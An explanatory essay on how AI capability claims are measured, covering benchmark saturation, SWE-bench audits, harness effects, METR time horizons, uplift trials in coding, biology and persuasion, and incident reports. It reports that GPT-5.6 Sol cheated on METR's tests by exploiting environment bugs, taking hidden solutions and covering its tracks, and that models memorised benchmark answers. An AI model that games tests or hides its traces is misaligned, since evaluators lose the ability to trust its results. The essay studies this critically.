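Saturation is a different problem. It sets in when the top scores are so near a benchmark's real maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. Epoch AI's combined score, the ECI, gets round this. It rests on the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark follows

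score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old one saturates.

Suppose a is 0.2. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one five points more capable scores 73 per cent. A model 20 points above the difficulty scores 98.2 per cent, and five more points raise that only to 99.3, so the same gain in capability is much harder to see at the top of the range than in the middle. However, the index cannot remove errors that many of its benchmarks share. If developers train heavily for this kind of test, C will rise whether or not the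 models become more useful.

### Retries and reliability

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, it has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt, so it falls as k grows.

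| Success per attempt | At least one success in 16 | All 16 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | Almost never |
| 10% | 81% | Almost never |
| 90% | Almost always | 19% |
| 99% | Almost always | 85% |

The same percentage can support either framing, because the middle column matters to an attacker who can easily retry and needs to get in only once, while the last column matters to someone who gives the model 16 jobs and needs all of them done properly.

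The attacker also has to know which attempt worked. That is easy with a break-in, since the attacker either gets access or doesn't. Checking each set of instructions for making a pathogen could take months in a laboratory.

The formula applies to a single task and can mislead when applied to an average across tasks. A benchmark score of 10 per cent could mean that the model has a one-in-ten chance on every task, or that it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts at each task, the score would rise to 81 per cent in the first case and stay at 10 per cent in the second.

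Published scores are not always based on the same number of attempts (k). The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.2 per cent "within four attempts" on a test of whether it could work out what compiled programs do. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on 70 per cent of single attempts would get the same score.

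### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. In the largest review of benchmarks' construct validity, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

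Many of the problems with benchmarks come from how researchers choose questions. Some reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles harder numbers. About a fifth of benchmarks also unintentionally test formatting, because they require answers in a special format and a model that knows the answer can lose the point by formatting it wrongly.

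These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Still, such disagreement could not plausibly turn "fewer than 10 per cent" into a majority. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that now get the most attention. Promoters who take a high score as evidence of "reasoning", and critics who take a low score as evidence of its absence, are usually assuming an untested link between the score and reasoning.

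### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning models", which write out long workings before they answer. To avoid the usual faults of benchmarks, they used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.

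Shojaee and colleagues found that models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but that their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. The researchers suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and newspapers covered the paper widely.

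The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. His first main objection was that the models ran into limits on answer length or cut their answers short on purpose. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. His second was that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked the models as failing.

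The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible was correct, and the Apple team removed those cases from a revised version of the paper. The team pointed out that the models had already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings to solve.

The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for a 12-disk solution, but the models failed at about eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that had stopped early to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

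An independent replication also found each side partly right. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each puzzle. The model struggled with Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, even when they removed the problem of length by asking for only a few moves at a time. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

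Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he admitted running too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training. They could supply the method even though, in Apple's tests, they could not carry it out themselves over hundreds of moves, a difference that may not matter to someone who can run the program.

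Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a separate call to a small model and took repeated votes on it until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

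p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A system that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and does not vote can expect an error within about 100 moves. If it votes on each move until one answer leads by three votes, it has about a 34 per cent chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99 per cent. This works only if the errors are mostly independent, so the team also discarded answers whose length or format suggested confusion. People had divided the task into steps beforehand, which is often the hard part of real work.

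Apple's observation that those models could not carry out long procedures unaided has held up fairly well. But weaker models got thousands of times further with a different harness, so the suggestion of a fundamental barrier has not held up.

### The SWE-bench audits

Critics found unsolvable puzzles in an Apple research paper, and OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark the whole industry was using to measure progress. By early 2026 the best score on it had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had reached a limit.

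OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 59.4 per cent of the tasks to be seriously flawed. Some tasks had tests that depended on details the task never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. Other tasks had tests that checked for extra repairs that were not part of the task.

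About 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are flawed. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent, so the best score of 80.9 per cent was close to the real maximum. Some of the shortfall against the AI Digest survey's forecast may therefore reflect flawed tasks rather than slow progress.

OpenAI also found an error in the other direction. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three reproduced details they could only have learnt in training. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the task and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a detail that the task did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes in its reasoning.

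The faulty tests lowered the models' scores and the memorised answers raised them, and nobody knows which effect was larger. OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lax.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which uses longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and this time the reviewers also looked for tests so lax that incomplete repairs could pass. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1 per cent). After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

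The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of them. Lax tests and lucky guesses could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

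OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but it also had to retract its own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure for broken tasks, but the audit covered fewer kinds of fault.

These errors matter outside the software industry because companies use such scores to judge how dangerous a model is. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the benchmark, warned that a poor test could lead the company to underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities in important categories of risk.

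### One model, two harnesses

The same model can get two very different scores on a test even when the tasks are sound. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps part of it private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on such private sets, so that developers can't train on them.

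ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the hidden games at its maximum reasoning setting. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with a different harness, and the testing cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The difference came from how much the model could carry forward. Under the Standard harness on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. OpenAI had already shown how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had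 got past the first.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points more than at full effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning. That is true of these two settings, but the adapter lets the model keep what it has worked out, much as a person playing a game remembers the previous move. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies solutions.

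Astra's 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing models from different companies, because such comparisons need the same harness. Its 99.9 per cent is the better guide to what it can do when its developer sets it up well. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which Sol had scored in the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the gap was still very large, at 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had also mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses.

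### Scoring a model that cheats

METR's time horizon is a duration rather than a percentage score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

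METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, most of them in software. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 2.8 hours, and at least 99 per cent only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

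The method ran into trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how they treat those attempts:

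| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

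The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls, and METR has few of them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

Each rule also assumes something about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks properly, so 11.3 hours probably underestimates its ability. Counting it as success assumes that Sol could have done all of them, which is probably too generous. Leaving the attempts out is neutral only if Sol was no more likely to cheat on tasks it would have failed than on tasks it would have passed.

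The strict rule makes sense for someone who wants a job done, because a model that relies on stealing answers will fail when there is no answer to steal. The cheating itself also matters to someone worried about weapons, because finding a bug in a test environment and hiding the traces takes skill, and Sol used that skill in ways the testers had not intended. This is some evidence for the claim that AI acts outside its instructions. It does not show that nobody can stop it, since METR caught enough of the cheating to know that its estimate was unreliable.

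### What successes and failures prove

A genuine success proves that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure proves less, because testers may have used a poor harness, too small a budget or a bad prompt. Sol got past the first level of that game only after a change in two settings, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that it could not.

This asymmetry weakens the overestimation framing when critics argue from failures. To show that a model lacks an ability, they need evidence that competent people tried hard to bring it out, and even then the result holds only for that model and that amount of effort. A failure with ordinary settings is still good evidence about what ordinary users will get.

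Successes also need checking, because they can result from memorised answers, lax marking or cheating. Ruling these out can be hard even for a company with access to the models and many engineers, as SWE-bench shows. A single success also shows only that p, the model's probability of success, is above zero.

### From the test to the world

Even clean, repeated success on a test does not cover most of what happens outside it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says that good standard assessments are hard to develop because research benchmarks fail to capture real-world complexity. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 31 per cent of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

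The most important omission for the weaponisation framing is usually the defender. Take the model with a 10 per cent chance per attempt, and suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. With unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If d is 20 per cent, the model's chance of success is about 36 per cent, almost all of it from the first 16 attempts. In a test without a defender, the same model would have an 81 per cent chance of success within 16 attempts and would eventually be almost certain to succeed. A benchmark can estimate p but not d, which depends on how well the target is watched.

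A test can also make a model look safer than it is, because a determined attacker may build a better harness than the testers did, spend more on computing, or combine the model with human experts.

Gupta and Reddie define weaponisation to include an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, even if nobody intends to use it. Under that definition, a test alone could establish that a model is a weapon. They reject size as a measure of danger and propose "live" benchmarks that testers keep updating and that cover small, specialised systems as well as large models. Such tests would be harder to memorise and could reveal dangerous abilities before anyone used them. To learn whether people could use those abilities, researchers have to give them the model and observe what they can do with it.

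## Controlled trials with people

A randomised controlled trial can show whether using AI changes how well people do a task. Researchers randomly assign people, or pieces of work, to a group that may use AI or to one that may not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, AI is the likely cause. Benchmarks can't show this because they measure the model alone. Watching someone succeed with a model isn't enough either, because a student who finishes a hard task with a chatbot's help might also have finished it with a search engine.

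Researchers can report the effect as a difference or as a ratio. If 10 per cent of people succeed with AI and 5 per cent without it, the difference is five percentage points and the ratio is 2. "AI doubled the success rate" and "nine in ten people still failed with AI" would both be true. Each estimate has a 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

The size of the uplift depends heavily on what help the control group gets, since the best alternative to AI may be a programmer's usual tools, a web search or a paid professional.

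### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

METR ran a widely cited controlled trial in the first half of 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, which reduced the effect of differences in skill. When they could use AI, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

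| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Measured | 19% more (interval 2% to 39% more) |

The evidence that the programmers misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that they slowed down. The interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but their belief that they had saved 20 per cent of their time lies far outside it. This is a good reason to be wary of estimates by staff at AI companies of their own speed-up.

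Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them. They warned that people starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might still gain a lot.

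Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the "dominant narrative" that AI makes workplaces more efficient. The trial was a fair challenge to any claim in early 2025 that AI sped up every programmer, but it could not show that AI slowed programmers down in general.

Earlier trials had found gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one in which freelancers using GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished a standard task 56 per cent faster (21 to 89). They estimated their gain at only about 35 per cent, so people can misjudge AI's help in either direction. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial of 4,867 developers at several large companies that found an average gain of 26 per cent, mostly among junior staff.

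Becker and colleagues object that the Copilot task, a very basic web server, probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. They also criticise field studies that count lines of code or submitted changes, because AI can make code longer or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces even when they get no more done. Their own trial avoided this by defining the tasks before randomisation.

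### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers refused to work without AI. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero change.

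Some programmers declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting anything that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that all tasks take equally long, and that AI halves the time for 40 per cent of them and has no effect on the rest. The true saving is 20 per cent. If programmers withhold half the tasks that AI would speed up, those tasks make up only a quarter of the sample, and the measured saving falls to 12.5 per cent.

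METR therefore thinks that its figures probably understate the real gain, and that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This assumes that programmers know which tasks AI will speed up, although the first trial found that their expectations were wrong on average. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the assumption some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across all tasks, and 12 per cent on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to make much shorter.

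METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have changed who took part. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks he was supposed to do without AI.

People who favour AI have misused this trial much as critics have misused the first. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that cited the trial as proof of an "18% productivity boost". That figure came from the ten returning programmers, and METR had called the data unreliable. The posts also got the arithmetic wrong, since someone who needs 18 per cent less time per task can do about 22 per cent more tasks in a day.

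METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The method can track progress from one model to the next, but it cannot measure the gain over working without AI. METR published the result as a lightly reviewed note.

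Working faster with AI may also leave people with a poorer understanding of their work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code for them, and others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, those who had used it lost most of their lead, though they still preferred it.

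Something similar seems to happen in companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), an observational study of 718 firms, found that agents increased coding but that reviewing the code limited the gain in finished software.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the weaponisation framing depends on whether AI can give a beginner skills that normally take years to learn. RAND and OpenAI tested this in 2024 by asking people to gather information and plan on paper. Neither found a statistically significant gain from the models of the time.

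Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory whether AI helps novices do biology work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

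The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The AI group did better on some of the other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture (68.8 per cent against 55.3). That gap narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but dropping participants after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The AI group also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence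 than it may appear, because each person who got far in a task counts at every stage along the way.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers built a statistical model to combine all this information. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks as a whole, the estimate was 1.3.

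Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to do the physical steps. During the trial, AI users came to think the models helped them less, while participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped.

### How much the null result can rule out

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for high power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Far fewer people finished in both groups, and small counts make it hard to tell an effect from luck.

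The loss of power can be worked out from the trial's significance test. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of people who finished and calculates how often chance alone would put so many of them in the AI group. By convention, a result is significant if that probability is below 5 per cent. With five successes among the 76 people without AI, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes out of 77 for a significant result.

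Suppose AI really did double the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The AI group would then produce about ten successes on average, and it would reach 13 only about 21 per cent of the time. The number of successes without AI would also vary if someone repeated the trial, so the full calculation adds up every possibility:

power = Σ P(X = x) × P(Y ≥ y(x))

Here X is the number of successes without AI, Y is the number with AI, and y(x) is the smallest number with AI that would be significant when x people succeed without it. The total is about 29 per cent, so if AI had truly doubled the success rate, this trial would have missed it about seven times in ten. If AI had tripled the rate, the trial would have had a little over a 70 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculated a power of 36 per cent, but they doubled the odds of success instead of the rate. A trial would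 need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

The trial therefore doesn't show that AI gives novices no help, and citing it that way is underclaiming. But it is strong evidence against a large increase in their success rate. If AI had raised the rate to 20 per cent, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer successes less than once in a thousand trials. A panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent. The models of mid-2025 clearly did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

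A doubling from a very low rate could still matter to someone worried about lone amateurs if enough people tried. At the rates in this trial, 1,000 people trying would produce about 66 more successes. Real attempts would be harder, because the trial's laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### The same beginners' problem on a screen

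Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect for work done on a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With models from 2025, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

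The design was weaker than Hong and colleagues'. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 usually did one task each. The tasks came from benchmarks, many of which models already do well on. Someone who copies a good answer from a model gets a good score, so part of the uplift is the model's own score. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

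The two results are compatible. The models could provide much information that novices lacked, and novices could use it when the task only required an answer on a screen. In the laboratory, they also had to recognise the model's errors and do the work by hand. A company that relied on screen-based trials would probably overestimate what amateurs could make, at least with the models of 2025.

Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests with novices showed a notable gain in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this result contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

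### AI against professional persuaders

Trials of persuasion have found large effects with narrow intervals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

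These experiments compared AI with people, rather than comparing people who had AI with people who did not have it. They still measure uplift, because a skilled human persuader is the next best help for a campaign that wants to change minds.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
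| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

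The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits, its lead disappeared and it did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, from −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was restricted. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of *accurate* claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false. These correlations are between group averages, so they cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion. If they did, that is worrying, because a propagandist would lose little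 by making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as "more than 3x". That ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be about 11 at the bottom of that range and a little over 2 at the top.

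When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. An election campaign might need only a few days of influence. People may also talk to an AI many times, but nobody tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

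These trials refute the claim that AI is no better than a skilled person at changing minds by text. They don't show that nobody can defend against AI persuasion, because each participant heard only one side, but in a real campaign both sides can use AI. A real campaign must also reach people and hold their attention, whereas the trial participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation.

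### Moving targets and missing people

Trials take months, and models change in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 while Hong and colleagues' participants were still in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the last session. This delay matters more for null results than for positive ones. If an older model out-argues champion debaters, a newer one probably can too, but an older model's failure to help novices is much weaker evidence that newer ones would fail too. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

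Volunteers also differ from determined attackers in ways that bias the results in both directions. The laboratory novices could not study at home, ask an expert or continue after eight weeks, while an attacker could do all three. But the novices also had hourly pay, a working laboratory and no reason to fear the police. They may not have got the most out of the models either. All had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

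Average success rates can obscure a large effect on a few people, and those people matter most. Suppose that each novice has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task, and that AI raises this to 90 per cent for one person in 100 and does nothing for anyone else. The average success rate rises only from 5 to 5.85 per cent, which no trial of this size could detect. A group of 77 would also have a 46 per cent chance of including no such person.

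## Reports of AI-assisted attacks and incidents

Trials cannot recruit spies or working criminals, so people learn what spies and criminals do with AI from incident reports by AI companies, security firms, police and victims. They also rely on these reports for evidence of what AI systems have done without permission.

A reliable incident report proves that an event happened and refutes any claim that it could not. It cannot show how often such events happen, because investigators write about attacks that somebody noticed and tend to choose striking ones. A single report also rarely shows whether the attack would have succeeded without AI.

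### What a checkable report contains

Outsiders can check a report on an AI-assisted attack if it includes:

- Technical traces, which security researchers call indicators of compromise. These include the network addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files, and other organisations can look for them in their own records.
- Victims whom the report names, or who confirm the attack themselves.
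- The share of the work that AI did, and how the investigators measured it.
- The failures, meaning the targets that held out and the mistakes the AI made.
- A comparison with similar attacks made without AI.

Investigators may have good reasons to withhold some details of an incident. Victims may ask for privacy, and police may not want a suspect to know what they have found. Readers then have to trust the investigators about the details they can't see.

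The share of attacks that involve AI can greatly overstate its effect if it isn't compared with what would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals use AI at some stage in 80 per cent of their attacks, but only one in 20 of those attacks would have failed without it. Then only 4 per cent of all attacks succeeded because of AI. A headline reporting the 80 per cent would be accurate about how many attacks involve AI, but reading it as a measure of the harm AI adds would overstate that harm by a factor of 20.

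### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a hacking group that it called GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state was sponsoring. According to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic said the group had manipulated its programming agent, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 targets worldwide, and that the agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in by itself. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

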